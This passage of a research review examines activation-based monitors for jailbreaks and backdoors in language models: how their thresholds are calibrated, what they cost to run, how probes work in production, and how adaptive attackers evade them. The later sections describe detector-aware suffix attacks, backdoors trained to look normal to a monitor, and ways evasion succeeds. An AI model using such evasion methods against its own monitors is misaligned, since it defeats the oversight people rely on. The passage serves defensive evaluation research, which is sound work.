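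A more direct approach is to set the threshold on whole responses. The developer runs the monitor on harmless responses, records the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that only 0.1% of these maxima exceed. This accounts for repeated testing and correlation without modelling either. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. But a threshold set this way gives the intended false alarm rate only for responses about as long as those in the sample. It is also higher than a threshold set on single tokens, so weak evidence takes longer to trigger an alarm or never does.

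A delay of 20 or 30 tokens may be harmless when a model is starting to write a long set of instructions. It matters more for an agent, whose whole command to a computer may be shorter than the delay. The system would then have to hold the command until the monitor had checked it.

### Thresholds that miss their target

A threshold can also be wrong because the sample used to set it was too small or came from the wrong source. Min and colleagues used 200 harmless examples and aimed for a 10% false-positive rate, but overshot it on backdoors as well as on jailbreaks. The rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests, and the averages for the four models ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%.

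Stricter false-alarm targets need far more harmless examples. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 200 harmless examples, a new harmless case will exceed it about 0.5% of the time on average, so 200 examples are too few for a target of 0.1%. With 999 examples, the average is 0.1%, but there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is 0.3% or more. With 10,000 examples, about ten scores should lie above the threshold for a 0.1% target, so the rate still has a relative random error of around 30%.

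More data doesn't help if people use the service differently. Min and colleagues' fingerprinting detector needed separate examples for emails and programming questions. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. They accepted this trade-off when they chose the threshold, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on security questions a weight of 2. A company that sells to security teams would need different weights.

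The refusal rate can be lower in production than on the calibration data. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. But their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists would probably be refused more often than average.

### Reading, storing and computing

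The table compares five designs on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The storage figures and operation counts are estimates based on the detectors' descriptions, while the running times are measurements on similar models.

| Detector | What it reads | Numbers stored | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer linear probe | One layer, last prompt token | 4,097 | 8,000 operations per prompt |
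| All-layer linear probe | Every layer, every token | 131,000 | 262,000 operations per token |
| Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting | Every layer, last prompt token | 263,000 | Under 0.1% of running time |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Every layer, last prompt token | 210 million | 0.6 billion operations per prompt |
| TrajGuard | Eight layers, every answer token | About 2 million | 5.2 ms per token, including its judge |

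Running the model takes about 16 billion operations per token, so even comparing a prompt with 1,600 stored examples at every layer takes fewer operations than generating one token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a larger model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

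Measuring the movement of hidden states takes little more computation or memory than measuring their position. A displacement takes one subtraction per entry, and a linear classifier on displacements between layers needs no extra computation, because its weights can be rewritten as weights on the hidden states. A detector that measures movement between tokens has to store the previous token's states, which takes a small amount of memory.

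Detectors need a lot of computation when they run a language model again, as LLMScan does for every prompt and TrajGuard does after an alarm. Even so, Liu and colleagues measured much less delay per token for TrajGuard than for the text classifiers Llama Guard 3 (38.5 ms) and Qwen3Guard (42.8 ms).

Training a detector on long prompts requires a lot of memory. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes for one layer and 260 gigabytes for all 32. Kramár and colleagues used only one layer, but the hidden states of their long prompts still didn't fit in their processors' memory. Moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive as on short prompts. Their best designs trained only on short prompts were nearly as accurate, with a weighted error of about 2.5%, compared with 2.4% for those trained on long prompts. A trajectory detector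 that has to learn from every layer and every token would need to store and move even more data.

### Probes in production

The Anthropic system in the month-long trial guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors each exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller Claude model also scores the exchange, and the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier works better than combining two classifiers because the probe makes rather different mistakes from the classifier.

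The table shows how Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier ones. Computing cost is relative to the first.

| System | Computing cost | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

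The new system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from the probe. Updating the larger classifier and the software around it had already cut that classifier's computation to a third. A better measure of what the probe adds is the eightfold saving over the two-classifier system. The probe did not reduce refusals, since both systems that read the whole exchange without it refused slightly fewer requests.

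In the experiments behind the system, the probe reads the hidden states of all layers, joined into one vector. It averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a moving average in deployment, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training labels also apply to a whole exchange, even though the harmful part may come late. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed score. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. Low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful answer then add almost nothing to the penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them worked best. Using every layer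 also worked better than using fewer, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google selected reads only the user's input, at one layer in the middle of Gemini. Its score is the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. They also tested a version that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this version made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. They say their findings informed the probes Google deployed, but they don't say which design Google uses. They did not study when to stop an answer partway through.

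Both designs combine information over tokens, but token order affects the result only because smoothing groups neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's probe also combines information over layers. It receives every layer's state, so it can learn any linear rule based on displacements between layers. Neither design computes speed, curvature or any other nonlinear measure of movement, and neither paper tests whether adding one would help.

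Anthropic also runs monitors based on its interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model is computing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools for translating internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors have a harder task than the weapons probe because they are meant to detect misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and nobody has a comparable supply of labelled examples of it.

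## Adversaries who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks designed without the detector in mind. An adaptive adversary knows how the detector works and designs the attack to evade it. Trajectory detectors might have an advantage here, because an attacker who can disguise a hidden state at one layer may find it harder to disguise the whole path. Zhang and colleagues, who built Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, and Min and colleagues, who built the fingerprinting detector, both make a version of this argument and tested their detectors against adaptive adversaries.

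### Prompt attackers and training attackers

The two papers assume different attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker can change the prompt but not the model's weights, so the attacker has to find text that makes the model comply and also looks harmless to the detector. The attacker has full "white-box" access, which means a copy of both the model and the detector. That is realistic for an open model with a published detector, but a customer of a commercial chatbot would normally have much less information, so these tests are harder on the detector than most real attacks would be.

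In Min and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls training, plants a backdoor in the model and publishes it. Someone else then downloads the model and adds a detector. By changing the weights, the attacker can change how the model represents the trigger, which gives them much more freedom to make misbehaviour look normal than an attacker who can only write prompts. A company that trains its own model mainly has to worry about prompt attackers, unless someone tampers with its training data.

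TrajGuard has not been tested against either kind of fully informed attacker. Liu and colleagues assumed only partial knowledge of the defence, and they describe an attacker with full access as an open challenge. TrajGuard's design may also help such an attacker, who can evade detection by fooling either the hidden-state monitor or the judge.

### Prompts designed to evade detection

Zhang and colleagues adapted an optimised-suffix attack published in 2023 to each of five detectors separately. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that jailbroke the model, the share that the detector caught, and an estimate of the share that succeeded and escaped detection.

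| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81%, 4%, 78% | 90%, 0%, 90% |
| SaP | 62%, 0%, 62% | 92%, 0%, 92% |
| HSF | 67%, 28%, 48% | 90%, 0%, 90% |
| GradSafe | 57%, 12%, 50% | 81%, 0%, 81% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 72%, 76%, 17% | 88%, 85%, 13% |

The first four are static detectors. SaP checks whether the hidden state at one layer lies inside a region learned from safe prompts, and GradSafe uses the model's gradients instead of its hidden states. On average, 60% of the attacks on these four detectors succeeded and escaped detection on Llama 2, and 88% did on Vicuna.

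Detection rates on ordinary attacks were of little use in predicting how well a detector would handle attacks adapted to evade it. HiddenDetect caught 83% of unadapted suffix attacks on Llama 2, but almost none of the adapted ones. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics dropped much less, from 93% to 76%.

Evading the detector also seems to make attacks less effective. Zhang and colleagues ran 27 variants of the attack on Llama 2, using three versions of it and different amounts of pressure to evade detection. In the worst case, the detector caught only 29% of the attacks, but only 21% of the attacks still jailbroke the model.

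### How reliable the evasion rates are

The estimates in the last position of each cell are products, not counts:

$$\text{evasion rate} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate and TPR is the share of attacks detected. The formula is correct only if the detector is equally likely to catch successful and failed attacks. Suppose that of 100 attacks, 50 succeed and the detector misses 50. The formula gives 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the missed attacks failed, to 50%, if they all succeeded.

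The detection rates do seem to include failed attacks, since Zhang and colleagues list a detection rate of 100% for several variants that never jailbroke the model. In that case, the true evasion rate could be anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} - \text{TPR}) \ \le\ \text{true rate} \ \le\ \min(\text{ASR},\ 1 - \text{TPR})$$

For Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the range is 0% to 24% on Llama 2 and 3% to 15% on Vicuna. The product is exact where a detector caught nothing. The lowest possible rate for any static detector is 39%, for HSF on Llama 2, so Manifold Trajectory Kinetics did better in this comparison whatever the true rates are. The range is wider for some of the other variants. In one, 38% of attacks succeeded and the detector caught 52%, so the product is 18% but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 38%.

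The error could go in either direction. Evading the detector may weaken an attack, which would make the true rate lower than the product. Alternatively, the model may refuse the same blatant prompts that the detector catches, which would make the true rate higher. Counting the attacks that both evaded the detector and jailbroke the model would give the true rate.

The detection rates for the 27 variants also appear to come from far fewer than the 500 attack prompts the paper describes. Of the 19 rates below 100%, 16 match a whole number of prompts out of 21 (76%, for example, is 16 out of 21). Only about a fifth of whole percentages fit this pattern, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

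The 76% in the table is one of these rates. If it does mean 16 out of 21, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 89%. With 500 prompts, it would run from about 72% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar set of variants for Vicuna, so a different variant might have done better on that model.

They also report that the detector caught 85% of attacks on average across the 27 variants. Attacks that rarely worked raise this average. One of the three versions of the attack jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time in seven of its nine variants, and the detector caught every prompt in those seven. Without that version, the average is 80%.

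### The problem of substitute attacks

Optimised attacks normally use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower a score. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics makes this difficult because its ranks change only when reference prompts swap places in the ordering, and the cutoffs in its isolation forest add further jumps. A small change in the input therefore usually leaves the score unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to alter the input.

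Zhang and colleagues had to give their attacks smoother substitute goals, which they expected to lower the detector's score indirectly. When such an attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the substitute may be a poor proxy for the real goal, since an attack can make steady progress on the substitute without improving any rank.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that good substitutes are hard to recognise in advance. They considered one of the three versions the strongest because its goal most closely resembles what the detector measures. It had the highest average jailbreak rate, at 64%, but the detector caught 83% of its prompts, compared with 77% for a simpler version. The version that mostly failed had the highest estimated evasion rate, at 19%. With about 21 prompts per version, these differences could be noise. Either way, they give little reason to think that the researchers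 found the best available attack. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation for the detector's robustness a conjecture and accept that future attacks may break the detector.

Something similar has already happened with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed a defence called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which finds the training images closest to a new image in the classifier's hidden layers. Their tests suggested that it resisted adversarial examples, and its neighbour search is hard to attack with gradients for much the same reason that ranks are.

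A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, presented a gradient-based attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. They had doubted the defence because attackers had already beaten many others that inspected hidden layers statistically. *AdvKnn* (2019) then approximated the gradients that a nearest-neighbour classifier does not provide, and *ASK* (2021) reported a more effective attack on the hidden layers and also used it to train more robust classifiers. The first tests of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors were therefore a poor guide to how it would fare once other researchers had worked on attacking it.

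The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens in a prompt, which makes it harder to follow an approximate gradient. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics may therefore withstand attacks for longer than its predecessor. But the lack of a usable gradient hinders one method of attack and doesn't show that evasive prompts are rare.

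Some attacks, such as those that refine a prompt by trial and error, don't need gradients, but Zhang and colleagues adapted only the suffix attack to their detector.

### Backdoors trained to look normal

The attacker in Min and colleagues' test doesn't face this obstacle, because the fingerprinting score changes smoothly with the hidden states. The attacker knows the whole method, including how the defender will calibrate it, and trains the backdoor both to work and to avoid detection. The test used Llama 3 8B and three backdoors that make the model respond with negative sentiment.

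Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that got through, first for the full detector and then for a version that uses only the third-from-last layer.

| Trigger | No pressure to evade | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0%, 0% | 0%, 27.5% | 15.5%, 97% | 16.5%, 90% |
| Phrase that sets a context | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 98.5% | 4%, 97% |
| Instruction | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 35% | 76.5%, 100% |

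The full detector held up far better than the single-layer version. Min and colleagues say this is because an attacker can easily suppress the evidence at one layer but has much more trouble suppressing it at every layer at once. By their description, the training penalised only the full detector's score, so the single-layer version failed against an attack that wasn't aimed at it.

They also argue that there is a natural limit to what the attacker can achieve, because a backdoor under enough pressure to look normal would stop working reliably. The first two rows are consistent with this, but the last row isn't, because the share getting through jumped from 0% to 76.5% at the highest pressure they tried. Nobody knows what higher pressure would do, including whether the other two backdoors would show a similar jump.

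The low numbers are also hard to interpret because Min and colleagues don't report how well the retrained backdoors worked without a detector. If evasion training damaged a backdoor, some of the apparent protection came from that training rather than from the detector. They don't report the false-positive rate on the retrained models either.

One kind of backdoor got past the detector without any attempt to evade it. When Min and colleagues trained models to respond to any of several triggers with negative sentiment, the detector missed 77% of the attacks on Llama 3 8B and 77.5% of those on Qwen2.5 14B. The models had started to show the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts too, so triggered and clean prompts produced similar hidden states. They leave these two cases out of their main averages because the method assumes that a backdoor stays hidden until someone triggers it. The assumption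 is reasonable for a stealthy attacker, since a user might notice a backdoor that leaks into ordinary answers. If it does leak, though, a detector calibrated on the suspect model can learn to treat the misbehaviour as normal.

Min and colleagues leave testing their detector against adaptive prompts to future work, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their detection rates for those attacks therefore apply only to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

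### Does motion make a detector harder to fool?

The next table sorts the adaptive results for hidden-state detectors by what each one measures. The fingerprinting results are those at the highest pressure.

| | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | HSF caught 0% and 28%; SaP caught 0% | HiddenDetect caught 0% and 4%; Manifold Trajectory Kinetics caught 76% and 85% |
| Displacement | Single-layer fingerprinting let through 90% to 100% | All-layer fingerprinting let through 4% to 76.5% |

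Manifold Trajectory Kinetics belongs in the top row because its ranks measure position, so its good results are evidence for a broad static detector. The fingerprinting detector measures movement, but the single-layer version it beat does too, so its advantage again came from covering more layers. Comparing the two rows also doesn't show whether measuring movement helps, because they involve different attackers and kinds of attack.

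Reading more layers or more activations doesn't guarantee that a detector is robust. HiddenDetect failed even though it used 14 of the 32 layers in Llama 2, according to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues, who nevertheless blame the failure on its use of a single layer. It measures only alignment with a fixed refusal direction, so an attacker can change the rest of the state without affecting the score. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that other researchers have also bypassed detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to thousands of raw activations.

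Derya and Sunar's own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, is another static design that holds up against attackers who know it. Despite its name, it computes no displacements. It measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt, and flags prompts whose numbers are unusual. The best attack by a fully informed prompt attacker succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. Derya and Sunar suggest that the attacker faces a conflict, because a jailbreak has to alter the model's refusal signal to work, and the detector looks for that alteration. If they are right, the choice of what to measure may matter more than whether the detector measures movement. The 7% can't be compared directly with the 17% and 13% for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, since the attacks and models differ.

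Tracking motion between layers may also add no protection of its own. If an attacker could make the hidden state at every layer match that of the same harmless prompt, every displacement between layers would match too.

Real forgeries are imperfect, and measuring the motion between layers could help detect them. Suppose the hidden states at two neighbouring layers have a length of 200, the step between them has a length of 10, and the attacker matches each state to within a distance of 1. Each error is at most 0.5% of the state's length, but the two errors can add up to 2, which is 20% of the step's length. A detector that measures the step might notice this when an unscaled static detector wouldn't. But if the forgery is off by the same vector at both layers, the errors cancel and the step matches exactly. None of these studies has tested which case is more common.

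For paths from token to token, a detector with a memory can even make things easier for the attacker. Thapliyal shows this for a simple linear classifier that updates a running state after each token. In one dimension, the update is

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the new token's input and $a$ determines how much of the old state carries over. Suppose $b$ = 1 and an attacker can change each input by 0.01. If $a$ = 0.9, old changes fade, and the total effect on the state can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If $a$ = 1.1, the changes compound, and after 100 tokens the effect can reach about 1,378.

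When the effects of earlier changes fade, one can prove that no combination of small changes would reverse a particular decision. Penalising a long memory during training raised the share of toxic-comment classifications with such a proof from 41% to 59%. A proof is stronger evidence than surviving any number of attacks, but it covers much less. This one applies to the simple classifier, not to Thapliyal's jailbreak detector, and it assumes small changes to the vectors of existing tokens. It doesn't cover an attacker who adds a paragraph or rewrites the request.

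### What a convincing test would include

To find out whether motion makes a detector more robust, researchers would need to attack four versions of the same detector, which use either position or displacement, at either one layer or all layers. The versions should have the same training examples, scaling and type of classifier, and the attacker should adapt to each one separately with the same computing budget. If displacement at all layers did no better than position at all layers, the benefit would come from using more layers. A fifth version that uses both position and displacement would show whether motion adds anything to position.

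Researchers should design the attacks as carefully as the detectors. At least one attack should use gradients where they exist, one should use several substitutes for gradients where they don't, and one should rely on trial and error. People who didn't build the detector should design some of the attacks, since its inventors have little incentive to keep looking for one that breaks it. Researchers should also choose the best attack by how often it both succeeds and evades the detector. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by jailbreak rate alone, which can favour an attack that the detector catches easily.

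Researchers can check an attack by making its task unrealistically easy and letting it edit hidden states directly. If it still fails to fool the detector, the attack is probably faulty, because copying the states of a harmless prompt would be enough to succeed. Failure with real prompts is weak evidence that the detector is robust unless the attack has passed this check.

Researchers should then increase the attacker's budget until the attacker's results stop improving, and report the success rate at each budget. A single per-attempt rate can be misleading. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of succeeding and escaping detection, ten attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a copy of the detector could make those attempts in private and submit only the one that works, so the defender would never see the failures. A separate test should cover an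 attacker who learns only whether a prompt was blocked, which is closer to what someone using a commercial service would know.

Researchers should test several hundred harmful requests and report, with confidence intervals, how many attacks both obtained the forbidden behaviour and escaped detection. They should measure the false-positive rate on new harmless prompts, including role-play and other unusual text, because a detector can appear robust by flagging anything strange. For backdoors, they should also report how often each one works with the detector switched off, and repeat the training on several models and tasks.
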